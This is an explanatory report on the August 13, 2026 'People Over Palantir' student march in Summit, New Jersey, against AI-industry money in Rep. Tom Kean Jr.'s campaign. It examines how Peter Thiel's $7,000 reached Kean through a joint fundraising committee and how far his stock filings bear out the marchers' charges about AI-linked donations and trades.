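# The August 2026 student march in Summit, New Jersey, against AI company money in Rep. Tom Kean Jr.'s campaign

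## What happened in Summit on August 13, 2026?

On Thursday, August 13, 2026, high school students and other young people marched through downtown Summit, in northern New Jersey, to protest AI industry money in the campaign of their local congressman, Republican Tom Kean Jr. They called the march "People Over Palantir", after a data-analysis company that works for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests, detains and deports immigrants. The marchers wanted Kean to stop taking money from AI companies and to return $7,000 from Peter Thiel, Palantir's billionaire co-founder. The organizers estimated the crowd at more than 100. The march was part of Dump Big Tech, a national week of protests during Congress's August recess, less than three months before the midterm elections on November 3.

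Kean, the son of former New Jersey governor Thomas Kean, had represented New Jersey's 7th Congressional District (NJ-7) since January 2023. The district runs from the suburbs of Union County, where Summit lies, west to the Pennsylvania border. Both parties can win the seat, which Kean took from Tom Malinowski, a Democrat who had taken it from a Republican four years earlier. Kean had also been away from Congress for a good part of 2026. *Missing Republican Returns to Work With Jaw-Droppingly Greedy Plan*, a hostile Daily Beast article, put the time he spent "unaccounted for" at more than 100 days.

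Thiel made his first fortune at the payments company PayPal, invested early in Facebook and has given to Republican candidates for years. Palantir, which he co-founded in 2003, sells businesses and government agencies software for combining and analyzing large data sets. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, is an outspoken defender of President Donald Trump, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp was raised in a liberal household outside Philly* (2025).

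### The march and the rally

Most of the known details come from *Palantir Tracks, ICE Attacks*, the organizers' own press release, published on the New Jersey politics site Insider NJ. According to the release, the marchers carried handmade banners, one reading "Palantir Tracks, ICE Attacks" and another "Rep Tom Kean: Dump AI and Big Tech". The organizers gave the rally's location as outside the Beacon Unitarian Universalist Congregation. They described the route only as "downtown Summit" and gave no starting point or time.

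The students who spoke there said that Palantir earns billions by supplying ICE with private data. They also said that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI profit from AI while its data centers (buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services) raise the price of electricity, use up drinking water and pollute neighborhoods. A youth member of Make the Road Action New Jersey, one of the organizing groups, said New Jersey families pay for Big Tech three times: through tax credits for data centers, through higher electric bills, and again when ICE uses their data against their communities. The organizers also accused Kean of trading more than $90,000 worth of AI stocks while in office.

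Older and better-known people also took part. Sunni Vargas, political director of the New Jersey Working Families Party, told officials unwilling to fight AI companies and their data centers to "step aside now". The Rev. Robin Tanner joined the rally, as did Greg Vartan, a former Summit councilman and the president of the Summit Democrats. Vartan argued that the issue should unite voters of all political views because nobody wants a data center in their backyard or Big Tech in control of the government.

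The press release begins with "Today" and carries no date. *Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI*, an opinion article published on September 14 in the left-wing magazine In These Times, gives the date as August 13 and reports that "scores" of young people marched against Kean in Union County. One of its two writers is a high school student who appears to have taken part, so the article does not independently confirm the organizers' account. "Scores" is compatible with the organizers' count of more than 100, but they described the crowd as "high school students and young people" in one sentence and as "people" in the next. At least some of the crowd were neither students nor especially young. No local news report, police estimate or dated photograph has turned up to confirm the number.

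No reply from Kean has turned up either. That is weak evidence of anything, because neither account mentions anybody asking him for one.

### The organizers

Three groups publicly backed the march. Make the Road Action New Jersey is the political arm of an organization of immigrant and working-class families, which explains the emphasis on ICE. The Climate Revolution Action Network organizes young people on climate policy and brought the concern about data centers and their power supply. The New Jersey Working Families Party is the state branch of a progressive party that works mostly by backing left-leaning Democrats. Sue Altman, Kean's Democratic opponent in 2024, had earlier run the branch.

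So this was a left-wing march, and with the head of the local Democratic committee among its speakers, it was more partisan than the phrase "student march" may suggest. The organizers also objected to money going to Democrats. The Jersey Vindicator reported that Make the Road had planned a protest for March 2 against Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey's 5th District, over $13,600 in Palantir money, by far the most in the state's congressional delegation. As in Summit, the aim was to get the congressman to give the money away.

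### What the marchers asked for

The demand "Stop taking money from AI companies" is imprecise, because US law has barred corporations from giving directly to candidates for Congress since 1907. People who refer to a company's money in a House race may mean any of three things.

They may mean a gift from a person who owns, runs or works for the company. The law caps such gifts at $3,500 per election in the 2026 cycle. The primary and general election count separately, so one donor can give a candidate $7,000, the amount from Thiel that the marchers wanted Kean to return. Much of Gottheimer's "Palantir money" also came from individuals. The Jersey Vindicator's list includes $3,300 from Karp in July 2024, when the cap was slightly lower.

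They may mean a gift from a corporate PAC, a political committee that collects money from a company's employees and can usually give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. Palantir has one, the Employees of Palantir PAC. Rep. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, announced in April 2026 that he had returned a donation from it, according to *Purge Palantir*, a campaign page of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization. Moulton's spokesperson said the campaign did not want Thiel's money, treating the PAC's money as Thiel's own, as campaigners often do.

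Or they may mean spending by a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. These sums are much larger. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, and that Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors the AI industry, was projected to spend $200 million on the midterms. Such money often pays for attacks. Maxwell School's *Ekbia Weighs In on the Rise in Election-Related Activities of Big Tech* gives the example of a pro-AI group's ads against Alex Bores, a New York politician who left a job at Palantir over its ICE contracts and later sponsored a state AI safety law.

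Kean could act on the first two by returning Thiel's $7,000 and declining checks from executives and corporate PACs. A super PAC doesn't need a candidate's permission to spend money, so he would have had nothing to refuse.

Other members of Congress had already agreed to something similar. Purge Palantir, a campaign against the company, keeps a list called "Palantir Payroll" of members who receive Palantir money. In *Palantir is really toxic*, an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, the campaign said "12 or 14" members seeking reelection had promised to take no more. The Maxwell School's summary also mentions Democrats in several states returning donations linked to Palantir. The students in Summit made a local version of this national request, but to a Republican whose seat could change hands.

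The organizers pledged to reach more than 100,000 voters in NJ-7 before the November election and "expose" Kean's record on Big Tech. The size of the promise is unclear because they used "reach" in one place and "talk to" in another, and a leaflet or a text message would satisfy only the first. Talking to that many voters would require more than 1,200 conversations a day for the 82 days between the march and the election.

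### The Dump Big Tech week

People's Action, a network of community organizing groups, announced that its sister institute was mobilizing for the national week with the Athena Coalition and Make the Road States. Tech Brew's *Protests outside NYC offices of Palantir, Google denounce data centers* also lists United Ratepayers and the environmental group Food & Water Watch among the organizers. Their call to supporters covered utility bills, water, pollution, jobs, schools, government tracking and the hundreds of millions of dollars that tech companies were putting into elections. Local groups picked their own targets, which according to Tech Brew included tech companies, elected officials in five states (New Jersey among them) and data center construction sites in Oregon and West Virginia.

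The action with the most recorded arrests took place on Monday, August 10, in Washington, DC. More than 30 student activists gathered at OpenAI's new lobbying office, a few blocks from the White House, after a training session run by the Sunrise Movement (a youth climate group), QuitGPT and the Young Democratic Socialists of America. Some occupied the front lobby and unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future". The arrests came two hours later. Sunrise counted 13, while Common Dreams reported only "several".

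Two protests followed in New York on Wednesday, August 12. Outside Palantir's unmarked office, demonstrators protested about ICE, most of them wearing masks because they feared the company would use facial recognition on them. In These Times reported a crowd of more than 300. Claire Valdez, a state legislator and Democratic nominee for Congress, spoke there in favor of keeping the technology and using it to shorten working hours, raise pay and help with climate change. A few blocks away, at Google's offices, protesters talked about the water and energy that data centers use, and one complained that Google forces AI on people who only want to search the web.

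The protest most similar to the Summit march took place the same Wednesday in Hazleton, Pennsylvania. Dozens of people rallied outside the office of another Republican congressman, Rob Bresnahan, and asked him to oppose new data centers and reject contributions from tech billionaires such as Thiel.

Common Dreams and the Summit organizers both referred to actions in more than 20 states. In These Times counted more than 40 actions over the month and "more than a thousand" participants. If those figures are roughly right, most of the events were small. The New York rally, the Summit march and an August 8 protest of more than 100 people in Ypsilanti, Michigan, would account for about half of the national total, leaving an average of perhaps a dozen or so people at each of the others. The Summit march was modest by most standards but was one of the largest in the campaign.

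### Who is behind the protests?

Well before August, conservative outlets were arguing that protests of this kind only look like the work of worried locals. In March 2026 Fox News examined a demonstration near Palantir's new headquarters in Aventura, Florida, and concluded from nonprofit filings, grant records and organizing materials that a donor-backed network had orchestrated it. One co-organizer was a chapter of the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which Fox News places in a network funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American-born Marxist businessman who lives in Shanghai. Another was Mijente, a Phoenix group that had received $1.6 million since 2020 from one of financier George Soros's philanthropies. A former prosecutor told Fox News that the protest looked more like a foreign influence operation than grassroots activism. City Journal, a conservative magazine, described the Palantir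 protests similarly and identified a group called the Anti-War Action Network as their leader.

Three weeks after the Summit march, Nomani (2026) took the argument further for Fox News in *‘No Kings’ protest network behind fight against AI data centers*. Nomani wrote that pro-China socialist groups had moved from protests against Trump and Israel into technology, and that their messages had then spread to conservatives and libertarians. The article drew on a study from Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, a free-market lobbying group. Berkemeyer gives the study's main numbers in *‘No Kings’ Network Exposed As Major Force Behind Data Center, Flock Opposition*. Social media posts that mentioned both data centers and Flock, a maker of license plate cameras, rose from 639 in the ten weeks before May 19 to 9,009 in the ten weeks after. The group thought that so steep a rise needed a catalyst,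 and that the catalyst was socialist organizers who had begun to link the two subjects. But of the posts whose politics it could identify, 81% came from conservative or libertarian accounts.

Those figures probably can't show who started the opposition to the cameras. They fit a left-wing idea spreading to the right equally as well as people with different politics getting annoyed by the same cameras in the same summer. 404 Media, a technology news site that has covered Flock for years, defends the second explanation. Its reporter had watched dozens of city council meetings and found opponents of every class and party. The site also noted that the lobbying group keeps most of its funders secret and has taken money from the pharmaceutical and telecom industries. Singham and the organizations he has supported deny acting at the Chinese government's direction. Prosecutors have charged none of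 them, though Berkemeyer notes that a federal grand jury in New York is investigating.

Very little of the foreign part of the objection applies to Summit. Neither Fox News' March investigation nor Berkemeyer's article names any of the three groups that organized the march. The nearest connection is a weak one through the Sunrise Movement, which helped lead the sit-in at OpenAI but was not among the Summit organizers. Berkemeyer includes Sunrise among mainstream groups whose activities have "intersected" with those of Singham's network. A milder version of the objection does hold, because established political organizations planned the march, timed it to a national campaign and used that campaign's slogans. They said so openly in their own press release.

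The larger problem for the Fox News account is that the right had its own, bigger protest movement. Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026) reported that a group called Humans First coordinated a nationwide day of action on July 18. It had more than three times as many events as In These Times counted for the left's campaign in August. The leader of Humans First, Amy Kremer, came up through the Tea Party, the right-wing populist movement of 2009, and helped organize the Trump rally of January 6, 2021, according to E&E News' *The right rises against data centers*. The group had scheduled at least 18 of the July rallies in Texas. It describes its goal as an "America First AI policy", according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). A week after the Summit march, Kremer was leading a bus tour against data centers,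 which Fox News covered in *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'* (Parks, 2026).

Humans First has drawn suspicion from both left and right. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* describes a meeting the group held in a New York church hall in March, where an associate of the Trump ally Steve Bannon represented the right and a former Sunrise figure was one of the organizers. A month later, the group rebranded as a conservative organization under Kremer. Schmad (2026) reported for Fox News that it had enlisted Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists for its July protests. Spitfire News, writing from the left, had already complained that MAGA Republicans were quietly running a group that courted New York leftists. Both charges may be partly true, since the organization is young and has changed hands, but they make it difficult to treat opposition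 to data centers as one side's invention.

Candidates in both parties had noticed voters' concerns about data centers. In Michigan's 7th District, the Democrat William Lawrence had not planned to campaign on data centers but did so because voters kept raising the issue, according to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026). Newsweek's *Republicans Turn on Data Centers After GOP Warns of Election Risk* (2026) reported that the district's Republican incumbent, Tom Barrett, was attacking "big tech billionaires" and had introduced a bill to protect local control over data center projects. Closer to Summit, dozens of people protested against a $1.8 billion data center in Kenilworth, a Union County town of 8,500.

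Vartan had good reason to tell the rally that data centers could unite voters, but ICE is a more divisive issue. Newsweek's list of Republicans who had turned against data centers includes Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, who publicized an order that had delayed projects waiting to connect to the state's power grid. Abbott is also one of the country's firmest supporters of Trump's deportation campaign, and is very unlikely to have joined a march behind a banner that read "Palantir Tracks, ICE Attacks".

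## How did Peter Thiel's $7,000 reach Kean's campaign?

The $7,000 that the marchers wanted Kean to return probably came from the $852,200 that Thiel gave in February 2025 to Grow the Majority, a committee through which Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, raises money for his party. Business Insider reported that the committee passed $7,000 each to 29 House Republicans. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks donations from people linked to Palantir, lists two contributions from Thiel to Kean's campaign, both dated March 31, 2025, that total $7,000.

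The claim that Kean's $7,000 was one of those 29 shares is an inference. Both committees had to file first-quarter reports with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law and publishes campaigns' reports. Those two reports would confirm or refute the inference. Other filings make a direct gift from Thiel to Kean unlikely but don't rule it out.

### One check, many candidates

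Thiel's $7,000 was the most he could legally give Kean for the 2026 race, according to the limits listed on the Kean for Congress donation page. A donor who wanted to give that much to every Republican in a close race would have to write dozens of checks. A joint fundraising committee instead takes one large check and divides it among several candidates and party committees, without exceeding the legal limit on what the donor can give each one. The speaker can therefore make one request in place of dozens from candidates the donor may never have heard of.

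Johnson's campaign announced the 2026 version of the committee in a press release on January 13, 2025. Mike Johnson for Louisiana's *Speaker Johnson Stays On Offense With "Grow the Majority" Joint Fundraising Committee* (2025) put the largest possible gift at more than $1 million. The next day, the committee registered its participants with the FEC. Grow the Majority's *Statement of Organization* (2025) lists the campaigns of Johnson, Kean and 29 other House incumbents, along with funds for 13 districts where the party had yet to choose a nominee. It also lists 21 state parties, the Republican National Committee (RNC), the National Republican Congressional Committee (NRCC, the campaign arm of House Republicans) and the Congressional Leadership Fund, a super PAC that supports House Republicans.

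FEC rules require all participants in a joint fundraiser to sign an agreement on how to divide the money before they start raising it. So Kean's campaign had agreed to take a share of Johnson's fundraising before Thiel donated.

Grow the Majority's donation page from the 2024 cycle listed the order in which it divided each check at the time. The first dollars went to Johnson's campaign and his leadership PAC (a fund that politicians use to help colleagues), the next to the NRCC, and the next to challengers and the super PAC. The incumbents, including Kean, split the portion between $130,500 and $209,700 equally, at which point they had all reached their limit. Anything above that went to the NRCC's building and legal funds, the state parties and the RNC.

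The limits rose for 2026 and the order may have changed, but $852,200 would have been far more than enough to fill every incumbent's share. A formula like this produces equal payments of $7,000, so they are not evidence of what Thiel thought of any of the 29.

### Did Kean get one of the 29 shares?

Thiel gave in February, but the tracker dates his contribution March 31. According to the FEC's *Date of receipt for campaign's joint fundraising proceeds, conduit contributions*, campaigns should date each donor's share by the day the joint committee received the money. Kean's campaign doesn't seem to do that with money from Grow the Majority. Kean for Congress' *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2025), which covers April through June, lists shares from the casino developer Steve Wynn, the trucking and racing magnate Roger Penske and the cable billionaire John Malone, all dated June 30,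 the day of Grow the Majority's transfer. The three men probably didn't all give on that day. March 31 was also the last day of a quarter, and is probably the date of an earlier transfer.

Kean's second-quarter report also implies that Grow the Majority had sent his campaign money before April. By June 30, it had transferred $313,337 to the campaign since the start of the election cycle. Because other committees also transferred money in the second quarter, at most about $255,000 of that could have arrived between April and June, so at least $58,000 must have come earlier.

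The best evidence that Thiel gave to Kean directly is Citation Needed's tracker. If 29 House Republicans each got $7,000 of Thiel's money, the tracker should list him as a donor to all 29, but it doesn't list him for Zach Nunn of Iowa, Ken Calvert of California or Rob Wittman of Virginia, who all belonged to Grow the Majority. By Business Insider's count, only 29 of the committee's 30 incumbents besides Johnson got the money. Kean may have been the one left out, because Thiel had already given him the maximum directly.

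Thiel's $7,000 seems more likely to have reached Kean through a joint fundraising committee. Such money enters the FEC's data twice, once when the joint committee receives it and again when each candidate reports the donors behind the transfer. Anyone adding up donations has to drop the second set of entries to avoid double counting, and Kean's may have been left in by mistake. Otherwise, Thiel singled out Kean for a personal check on the last day of the quarter. That's possible, since campaigns press donors for money before a quarter closes, but no other sign of a connection between the two men has turned up.

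### How much money was it?

Business Insider reported that the committee passed on "almost 90%" of Thiel's check, but the payments it listed add up to $791,700, or about 93%. The committee's expenses may explain the difference. According to the FEC, a joint committee deducts its expenses before transferring money to candidates, but each candidate reports the donor's share before expenses, so a campaign that reports a $7,000 contribution receives less than that.

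According to Kean's second-quarter report, one donor gave $3,500 through the Kean Victory Fund, Kean's own joint committee, and his campaign received $3,377.20 after costs. Costs can take a much larger share. In one transfer from a committee tied to Tom Emmer, the House majority whip, the donors' shares totaled $30,486, but the campaign received $23,403.

Grow the Majority's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2025) lists operating costs of $5.0 million against receipts of $45.1 million for the first nine months of the year, or 11%. That would leave 89%, and Kean's campaign would have received about $6,200 in cash from Thiel. This is a guess at what Business Insider meant by "almost 90%". The 11% includes months after the gift, and it doesn't explain why the listed payments fall $60,500 short of the full check.

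Kean's $7,000 was a small sum, equal to 0.8% of Thiel's check and about 0.1% of the $6.1 million that Kean raised through October 14, 2026. It was less than 1% even of the $970,532 he raised in the first quarter of 2025, a total reported in *Kean raises massive $971k to kick off 2026 re-election campaign* (Fox, 2025).

Transfers from joint fundraising committees made up about a third of what Kean's campaign had taken in for the 2026 race by the end of that quarter.

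### Thiel's return to political giving

Thiel had supported House Republicans as a group before. Fortune (2018) reported that he gave $101,700 to the RNC in July 2018, after earlier gifts of $66,000 to the NRCC and a contribution to Kevin McCarthy, then the House majority leader. He spent over $25 million in the 2022 midterms, mostly to help two former employees, JD Vance and Blake Masters, run for the Senate.

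Thiel then stopped donating. He told The Atlantic in 2023 that he would not give money to any politician in the 2024 presidential race, and that telling a reporter so would make it harder to change his mind. At the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2024, he said he would vote for Trump if someone held a gun to his head, but would not give to Trump's super PAC. These remarks explain why he stopped donating better than they explain why he resumed three months after Trump won.

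Thiel gave Grow the Majority $852,200, about 3.5% of what the committee raised in the first quarter of 2025. Moore (2025) reports in *Fossil Fuel and Finance Donors Pour Millions Into House GOP War Chest* that the committee raised more than $24.1 million that quarter, mostly from two dozen big donors. Thiel's check was not among the largest. The Texas oil billionaire Tim Dunn and the retired investor Rex Sinquefield gave $1.1 million each.

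Thiel gave more in 2026. In January, Fortune's *Peter Thiel makes his biggest donation in years* (2026) reported a gift to the campaign against a proposed wealth tax on California's billionaires. In February, he gave $1.5 million to the super PAC of the Club for Growth, a group that opposes high taxes and regulation, according to Bloomberg's *Billionaires Thiel and Uihlein Pump Millions Into Republican PAC* (2026). A group he backs also put $2.5 million into opposing a redistricting referendum in Virginia, according to Democracy Docket's *Peter Thiel-backed group contributes $2.5 million to oppose Virginia redistricting*. Kean's $7,000 is tiny next to these sums, and no known evidence suggests that Thiel gave it any thought.

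### Does this weaken the marchers' charge?

The way the $7,000 seems to have reached Kean's campaign weakens the marchers' charge, mainly as it applies to Kean himself. The money was Thiel's own, not an AI company's, though the marchers used it as their main example of an AI company donation. If it came through Grow the Majority, Kean didn't have to ask Thiel for it and Thiel didn't have to choose Kean. That makes it hard to see the money as payment for anything Kean did for Palantir, especially since 28 other members got the same amount. The check is more likely to have bought Johnson's attention than Kean's, if it bought anyone's.

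The marchers were right to name Thiel as the source of the $7,000. The FEC requires each participant in a joint committee to report its share as contributions from the original donors, so legally Thiel gave to Kean. Kean's campaign had also agreed in advance to take the money that Johnson raised. Thiel, a founder of Palantir, chaired its board when he made the gift and owned a large stake in the company, so he stood to gain from its government contracts.

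Others at Palantir also used this route. Citation Needed counts $1,732,200 in gifts to Grow the Majority from people linked to the company, including $20,000 from its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, in January 2025 and another $500,000 from him a year later. Under the 2024 formula, the $500,000 would also have filled every incumbent's share, so Kean may have received money from a serving Palantir executive as well. The tracker lists no such money, but it also omits the shares of Thiel's check that went to other members.

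Thiel's help to Kean may also have been worth more than $7,000. The 29 shares add up to $203,000, about a quarter of the check, and most of the rest would have gone to party committees. The NRCC spends heavily on close races, and the New Jersey Globe's *Kean raised more than $3 million in 2025 for NJ-7 re-election campaign* (Fox, 2026) called him the state's most vulnerable incumbent. Some of Thiel's money may therefore have helped Kean without passing through his campaign. This is a better argument than the one about the $7,000, but it is mostly an argument against how Johnson's committee works, since Kean had no power to return the party's share.

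## What do the records show about Kean's AI donations, stock trades and votes?

The marchers criticized Kean for more than Thiel's $7,000. In a press release on Insider NJ, they accused him of taking donations from AI companies and of making money for himself, as a sitting congressman, on trades in AI stocks that added up to more than $90,000. Sunni Vargas of the Working Families Party said AI companies give to politicians like Kean because they know he will "look the other way" while they pollute neighborhoods.

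The records partly support each charge. Kean took some money linked to AI, though the documented amounts are small. He made money on AI stocks, but the $90,000 figure is at best an estimate of the value of the shares traded, and it can't be confirmed from his filings. He also voted for a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The marchers didn't mention that vote in their press release, though it is better evidence for their case than anything they included.

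### Donations from AI companies

Citation Needed's *NJ H 07*, a page on the race for Kean's seat, has the closest figure to a total for his AI donations. In June 2026 it showed $26,500 in direct contributions to Kean from four cryptocurrency or AI companies and people associated with them, without separating the two industries. That figure probably includes Thiel's $7,000, since Citation Needed tracks Palantir's donors, which would leave $19,500 from everyone else.

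Kean's campaign had raised nearly $4.4 million by around the June primary, according to LEGIS1, a site that covers Congress. The $26,500 was about 0.6% of that.

The total may not include some later gifts. NOTUS's *Corporate PACs Kept Donating to Tom Kean Jr. During Capitol Hill Absence* lists four-figure contributions from the campaign's April to June 2026 filing, given by the PACs of SpaceX, General Motors, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, UPS, Comcast, New York Life, the power companies Entergy and Constellation, and the US arm of the shipping company Maersk.

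SpaceX best fits the marchers' charge. In February 2026 it took over xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, so by the spring its PAC belonged to an AI company. But SpaceX is also a rocket and satellite business that depends on federal contracts and licenses, and it had plenty of reasons to give to a member of Congress before it took over xAI.

The two power companies, Constellation and Entergy, are harder to classify. Constellation plans to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island to supply Microsoft, and Entergy is building gas plants for a Meta data center in Louisiana. Neither is an AI company in the ordinary sense, but both gain from the growth of data centers, and the marchers complained about electric bills at least as much as about chatbots. A definition of "AI company" based on the marchers' complaints would include both and leave out Coinbase, while one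 limited to developers of large AI models would leave out all three, and Palantir too.

A bigger unknown is how much the PACs of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta gave Kean. His campaign's FEC reports itemize the contributions, but the Kean for Congress report for July to September 2025 is 329 pages long, and the Kean for Congress (2026) report for the last three months of that year is another 248. The organizers published no tally from these reports and didn't name any company. Under the legal limits, the four PACs could have given at most $40,000 in total across the primary and general elections. Adding Citation Needed's $26,500 makes $66,500, or 1.5% of the $4.4 million. The companies' executives could also have given their own money.

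According to LEGIS1, some tech money was to be expected because Kean sat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and incumbents with such seats reliably attract PAC money from the industries their committees oversee. This explanation assumes less than Vargas's, since a company may give to everyone on a committee because it wants access to them, without expecting any particular member to overlook what it does.

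Citation Needed's page listed direct AI or cryptocurrency money for Kean but none for his Democratic opponent, the former Navy pilot Rebecca Bennett. That is some evidence of a difference between them, but it doesn't show that Bennett refused tech money, because the page covers only particular companies and people and dates from the month of the primary. Bennett had raised $8.1 million by mid-October, about $2 million more than Kean, according to *Rebecca Bennett ousts Rep. Tom Kean Jr. in 7th District* (Salant, 2026). Some of her money may well have come from people who work in tech. The organizers' press release doesn't mention her, so they didn't publicly ask of her what they asked of Kean.

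### How to read a stock filing

Members of Congress must report any stock trade worth more than $1,000 within 30 days of learning about it, and no more than 45 days after the trade. They file a periodic transaction report, which lists each trade on its own line with the stock, the account, the trade date and the date the member learned of the trade. P marks a purchase, S a sale, and "S (partial)" a sale of part of a holding.

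The form gives the value of a trade only as a range. The three lowest ranges are $1,001 to $15,000, $15,001 to $50,000, and $50,001 to $100,000. A box shows whether a sale gained more than $200, but not how much more.

A typical entry in Kean's *Periodic Transaction Report* (2026) for June shows that the Kean Family Partnership sold part of its stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company, on June 24 for between $15,001 and $50,000. Kean learned of the sale on July 1 and signed the report on July 15. Because the entry gives only a range, the sale could have brought in $16,000 or $49,000, and the uncertainty grows with each transaction added to a total.

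That report lists 18 trades, 16 in the lowest range and two in the next, worth between $46,018 and $340,000 in total. The headline of Hayes's *NJ Rep. Tom Kean reaped as much $340K in June stock trades* (2026), an article for the New York news site Gothamist, presents the $340,000 maximum as if it were income. But six of the trades were purchases, and the proceeds of a sale include what the owner originally paid for the shares.

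Only three of the 18 trades were in Microsoft or Alphabet. Most of the others were in investments unrelated to AI, such as Johnson & Johnson, the medical device maker Stryker, the insurer Markel and a Treasury note. Two trades from June 1 had also appeared in Kean's report for May, so adding up both reports probably counts them twice.

### Where could the $90,000 come from?

The organizers didn't explain how they reached "more than $90,000" or which stocks they counted. The figure may come from Kean's sales of Microsoft and Alphabet stock. His report for January 2026 lists one sale of Microsoft, and the June report lists another, plus two sales of Alphabet. The reports give each sale as a range, and the four together come to between $18,004 and $95,000. Using the top of every range could explain "more than $90,000", but "up to $95,000" would be accurate.

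They leave out an Alphabet sale of $15,001 to $50,000 in Kean's February report. With that sale included, the range is $33,005 to $145,000. Using the midpoint of each range, a common shortcut, gives about $89,000, slightly below the organizers' figure. Kean's March, April and May reports list no trades in either company.

The organizers' phrase "while in office" covers the period since January 2023. Amazon and Oracle can also reasonably be counted as AI stocks because both companies rent out computing power for AI. Kean's annual *Financial Disclosure Report* (2024) lists a purchase of Oracle stock in December 2023, and his report filed in 2025 lists a sale of Alphabet stock in December 2024. Kean's *Financial Disclosure Report* (2026) lists eight trades from 2025: four purchases of Amazon, one purchase and one sale of Microsoft, and two sales of Oracle.

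| Trades counted | Number | Lowest possible value | Middle of the ranges | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Alphabet, January and June 2026 | 4 | $18,004 | about $56,500 | $95,000 |
| Microsoft and Alphabet, January to June 2026 | 5 | $33,005 | about $89,000 | $145,000 |
| Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle, 2023 to June 2026 | 15 | $57,015 | about $193,500 | $330,000 |
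| The same, plus Adobe, Analog Devices, Texas Instruments and nVent | 26 | $68,026 | about $281,500 | $495,000 |

The last row uses the broadest definition, which includes a software company, two chipmakers and a maker of electrical and cooling equipment for data centers, among others. Even then, the lowest possible total is below $90,000, so the filings can't prove that Kean traded more than that much in AI stocks under any of these definitions. If Amazon and Oracle count, he probably did, because the total would be under $90,000 only if almost every trade was near the bottom of its reported range.

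The figure is less certain because the Kean Family Partnership, in which Kean has a 33% interest, made two of the five sales in 2026, both in the larger range. The forms don't make clear whether the ranges describe the partnership's whole trade or only Kean's share. If they describe the whole trade, his part of the five sales was worth between about $12,900 and $78,000, and even the top of that range is below the organizers' figure. His part of all 15 trades since 2023 would be between about $31,500 and $182,600.

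Kean signed his report for July five days after the march, so the organizers can't have used it. It added a sale of Alphabet stock and a purchase of Amazon stock, each in the lowest range.

### How much did he gain?

According to the press release, Kean profited from trading $90,000 worth of stock. That figure refers to the value of the stock traded, though a hurried reader could easily mistake it for his profit.

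The annual disclosure is more useful here because it shows the income from each holding, again in ranges. Kean signed the 2025 disclosure on August 13, 2026, the day of the march. It lists capital gains of $5,001 to $15,000 on Microsoft stock in his account at State Street, a Boston bank. His report for August 2025 shows that the shares sold for at most $15,000, so at least a third of the proceeds was profit.

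Oracle brought in more, with gains and dividends of between $15,001 and $50,000 in the State Street account and between $2,501 and $5,000 in the partnership. Little of this can have been dividends, which came to no more than $1,000 in either account in 2024. Kean's report for September 2025 dates the two Oracle sales to September 12 and 15, just after the stock had jumped by more than a third in one day on news of huge AI computing contracts. Selling Oracle that week required no inside information, but the profit certainly came from the AI boom.

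Kean made between $22,503 and $70,000 from Microsoft and Oracle stock in 2025. Alphabet paid only small dividends that year, and Amazon paid nothing. So the marchers were right that he had profited from AI stocks, probably by tens of thousands of dollars, though well short of $90,000 in that year. His gains from 2026 are not yet known. Hayes counted at least 10 trades in June with a gain of more than $200, which would be most of the month's 12 sales, but the count includes the medical and insurance stocks.

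The marchers could have made a stronger argument from the stock Kean kept. At the end of 2025, he, his wife and the partnership held between $360,008 and $900,000 of stock in Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle. Most of the 2026 sales only trimmed these holdings. A congressman with that much invested in four companies has a reason to want them to do well, whether or not anyone trades the shares. Kean reported no direct holdings in Palantir, Nvidia or Meta.

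### Who made the trades?

Kean's representatives say that other people make his trades. His spokesperson, Harrison Neely, told Hayes that the congressman has a "blind structure in place". Neely cited Wildstein's *Kean stays out of decisions involving personal investments* (2025), a New Jersey Globe article about a letter from Kean's attorney, Steve Roberts, to the House Ethics Committee. According to Roberts, independent professionals manage all of Kean's investable assets "without his input, prior knowledge, or direction".

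The trades look like the work of a money manager. On June 2, the State Street account sold part of its holdings in Alphabet, Microsoft, Johnson & Johnson, Markel and Stryker. Advisers sell this way to raise cash or rebalance a portfolio, and it would be an odd way to act on a tip about AI. Trading also continued while Kean was in the hospital with depression, which is easier to explain if someone else was making the trades.

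An earlier late disclosure also supports Kean. In September 2023, he reported six trades late and said the family partnership hadn't told him about them until that week, according to New Jersey Globe's *Kean self-reports stock trades left off earlier reports*. Kean and his siblings share the partnership, which their father set up.

Kean was slow to state in his reports who makes his stock trades. In May, the Washington Examiner's *Thomas Kean Jr. signs off on stock trades despite monthslong House absence* (2026) noted that it wasn't clear whether he or a representative had made the 13 trades he had certified since March. The four reports he signed between February and May don't address this. The one he signed on June 18, about three weeks after the article, includes a statement that third-party advisers initiate and make the trades without his input, and so do the next two.

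No evidence contradicts Kean's account, which is a good defense against a charge of insider trading but a much weaker one against a charge of conflict of interest. In a qualified blind trust, the arrangement the Ethics Committee approves, a trustee runs the money and the member doesn't learn what the trust has bought. Kean doesn't know about a trade before it happens, but he hears about it afterward and signs a public report that names the stock, so he knew he owned Microsoft and Alphabet whenever he voted on something that affected them.

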